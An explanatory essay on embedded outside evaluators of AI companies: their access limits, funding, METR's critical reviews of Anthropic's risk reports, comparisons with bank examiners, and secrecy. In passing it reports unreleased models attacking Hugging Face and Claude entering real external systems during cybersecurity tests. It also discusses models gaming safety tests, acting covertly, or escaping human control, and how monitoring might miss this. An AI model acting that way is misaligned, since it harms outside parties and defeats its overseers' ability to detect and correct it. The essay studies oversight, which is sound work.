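Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's limits, describing Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz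 was glad the pilot existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but thought it broke Altman's promise.

The ban on reporting publicly about internal models is the most serious restriction. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. If Transluce found signs of a similar danger in another unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public. The ban may not apply to all four organisations, because Apollo plans a report that covers OpenAI's internal use of models.

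Apollo has a different constraint. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also means Apollo can't report an engineer's account of a skipped test without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

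### Who pays

METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay Accenture, though it said when announcing the partnership that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). In that announcement, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

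Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a financial interest in the public trusting the technology. But it has far more staff than any non-profit in the field, and six people cannot examine everything a large AI company does. If governments or a common fund paid for evaluation, a company could not choose its evaluator by hiring one. Nobody has set up such a fund, and no standard yet specifies what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

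### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR published its most critical assessment of Anthropic on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team. The reviewers had done the work under an older arrangement that gave them much less access.

The evaluators were judging the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its makers did not intend. The report was published in August and covers February to July. In it, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Anthropic had called the risk "very low" in its previous report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

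To support its claim, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misbehaviour it already knew about would probably do little harm. It thought its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that ran through all of a model's behaviour. Testers could more easily miss a model that misbehaved only in certain circumstances, so for that case Anthropic relied partly on monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe.

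For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They did not inspect the systems or test the models. Anthropic had the right to redact their text or stop its publication, but did neither. They made only minor changes after Anthropic commented on the review.

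Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

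METR's agreement that the risk was low is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, and unless the safeguards also improve, the main reason for thinking the models safe will weaken. A news story that reported only the agreement would be accurate but would leave out most of what METR found.

Jurkovic and colleagues also found that examples left out of the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read the public report carefully and thought well of the monitoring would have been misled, even if every sentence they read was true. Readers can use a public document to check whether a company's argument makes sense and later hold the company to what it said, but they cannot tell whether the examples are typical, because the company chose them.

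Anthropic does not appear to have published a detailed reply or announced a change to its monitoring because of this review. Earlier reviews had more visible effects. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low but said that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It had expected the same after reviewing another Anthropic report in March (METR, 2026).

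### What closer access has turned up

Before METR had examined Anthropic's records, the company searched about 141,000 records of Claude's activity and found three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July 2026. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

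Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic's employees noticed the gap because they had to assemble a complete set of records for someone else, so the discovery required no special insight from METR's staff.

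In its first long assessment from inside Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, the company may have less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment. It took eleven weeks, from August to late October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

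The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said they were very unsure about that.

METR's private material also showed how the wording of a public report can hide uncertainty. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

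Anthropic's public statement that the figure was below 2 was defensible, since its estimate was 1.97 and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. But most readers would have taken the statement to mean that the figure was comfortably below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public would not have learned of that possibility from Anthropic's report alone.

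The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, so later reports may contain more. If they don't, the right to publish without a veto will matter less than it seemed to in October.

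### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators station in banks. American agencies keep examiners at the largest banks all year to read internal documents and question staff. METR's employees do similar work at Anthropic. Both arrangements let outsiders follow a decision as it develops instead of reading about it afterwards.

But the law gives bank examiners much more power. They can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. METR can ask Anthropic for a document and report a refusal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has there.

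Gyges also thinks METR has too few people. In 2012 the American banking regulator Thomas Curry told senators that his agency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. Even they did not prevent the "London Whale" trades, which cost the bank more than $6 billion that year.

METR is in one respect more useful to the public than a bank examiner, because it publishes its conclusions, while an examiner's ratings and detailed findings normally stay confidential. Bad publicity could matter to a company that presents itself as unusually careful. If METR left and explained why, Anthropic would have trouble finding an equally credible replacement. But that threat works only while the company cares more about its reputation for safety than about doing whatever METR objects to.

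People who share an office with the staff they assess may also become reluctant to criticise them. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that examiners were too deferential. One person he interviewed said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

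Beim relied on interviews, which cannot show how much deference changed the examiners' decisions. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) had a better comparison, because federal and state agencies take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners' leniency was associated with more bank failures. The researchers found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. They attributed the gap partly to the states' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. The study did not compare examiners who work inside banks with those who visit, but it suggests that well-meaning examiners can be too lenient.

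METR has some of the same risk factors. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with equally close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR also acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that needing good relations with the companies had influenced some of its judgement calls.

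Donors fund METR, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it still needs Anthropic's permission, as the academics who studied the 2020 election needed Meta's. OpenAI's rules provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help. METR's October review is evidence that it can still be blunt, but METR wrote that review without employee-like access, so later reviews by the embedded team will be a better test.

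### Good reasons to keep some things secret

Full openness would be a mistake here, even for people who distrust the companies. Someone who knew what a monitoring system misses could misuse a model without being detected. People who use Claude or ChatGPT did not agree to show their conversations to METR, let alone to everyone. Test results about biological weapons could help someone build one.

Trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company protecting its profits would say this, but people who fear a race to build more powerful AI should also want such information kept from rivals. Reuters adds that the facts a company guards most closely may be the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk. For example, training methods and computing power affect both a company's lead over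 its competitors and how quickly dangerous abilities might arrive.

Independent evaluators can partly resolve this by seeing the evidence and publishing a judgement, an approach close to O'Neill's "intelligent accountability". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science is too young for this to be enough. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a safety test only because it learned in training to game such tests. If evaluators publish judgements without evidence, other researchers can't find the evaluators' mistakes or develop common standards.

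Cotra's argument is strong for evidence about general methods, such as whether a type of test works, but weaker for a specific flaw that an attacker could use right away. METR's assessment partly supports both sides. Many of the redacted facts had several plausible interpretations, so outside researchers might well have read them differently, but they might also have used the facts to build faster AI.

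The stakes would be even higher if an AI company's model found a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, passwords and private messages. Restricting the details while engineers worked out replacements would make sense, because anyone who read about the attack could try it. But secrecy would also leave people relying on weak protection without knowing it, and another company or government might find the same weakness in the meantime.

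Temporary secrecy would be reasonable in such a case if the people who must repair the systems learned enough to do it. Telling only an intelligence agency would be a poor choice, since the agency might want to use the weakness against other countries. Without revealing to the public how the attack works, the company could let independent cryptographers examine the finding in confidence and say publicly how urgent the danger was. It could also give a date by which it expected to publish more.

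### Who asks questions for outside communities

The public can read METR's conclusions, its estimate of its own uncertainty, and its list of what Anthropic withheld. That is much more than OpenAI's 2025 commission shared from its private talks with the company's researchers. Specialists can use this information to question Anthropic, and legislators can use it to argue for stronger rules than California's SB 53.

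Little of the outside evaluators' work would help a tenant whose chatbot gives her the wrong date for contesting an eviction. The evaluators at OpenAI are studying deception, monitoring and loss of control, and METR's work at Anthropic has concerned similar dangers. Those dangers would affect tenants as much as anyone, so the evaluators are working partly on her behalf. But the companies chose the evaluators and agreed on the subjects with them, and neither company's announcement gives outside communities a say in either choice.

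Anthropic says that Accenture will bring an understanding of how businesses use AI. That understanding might extend to public agencies such as the city department that bought the housing chatbot. The department might care more about how many calls the chatbot saves than about a wrong deadline, which would matter most to the tenant. Transluce's other work covers child safety and manipulation, which are closer to the harms that families and state attorneys general have described in court. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight.

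Cambridge's 1977 ordinance put outsiders on university safety committees. An AI company could similarly let tenants' unions, patients' groups or teachers propose questions. The evaluators would investigate these under their usual rules on privacy and secrecy, and the groups would not need to see any code. A tenants' union could ask how often a model gets legal deadlines wrong, whether the company knew, and who decided that the error rate was acceptable. An evaluator with an employee's access could probably find out whether anyone at the company had measured the error rate.
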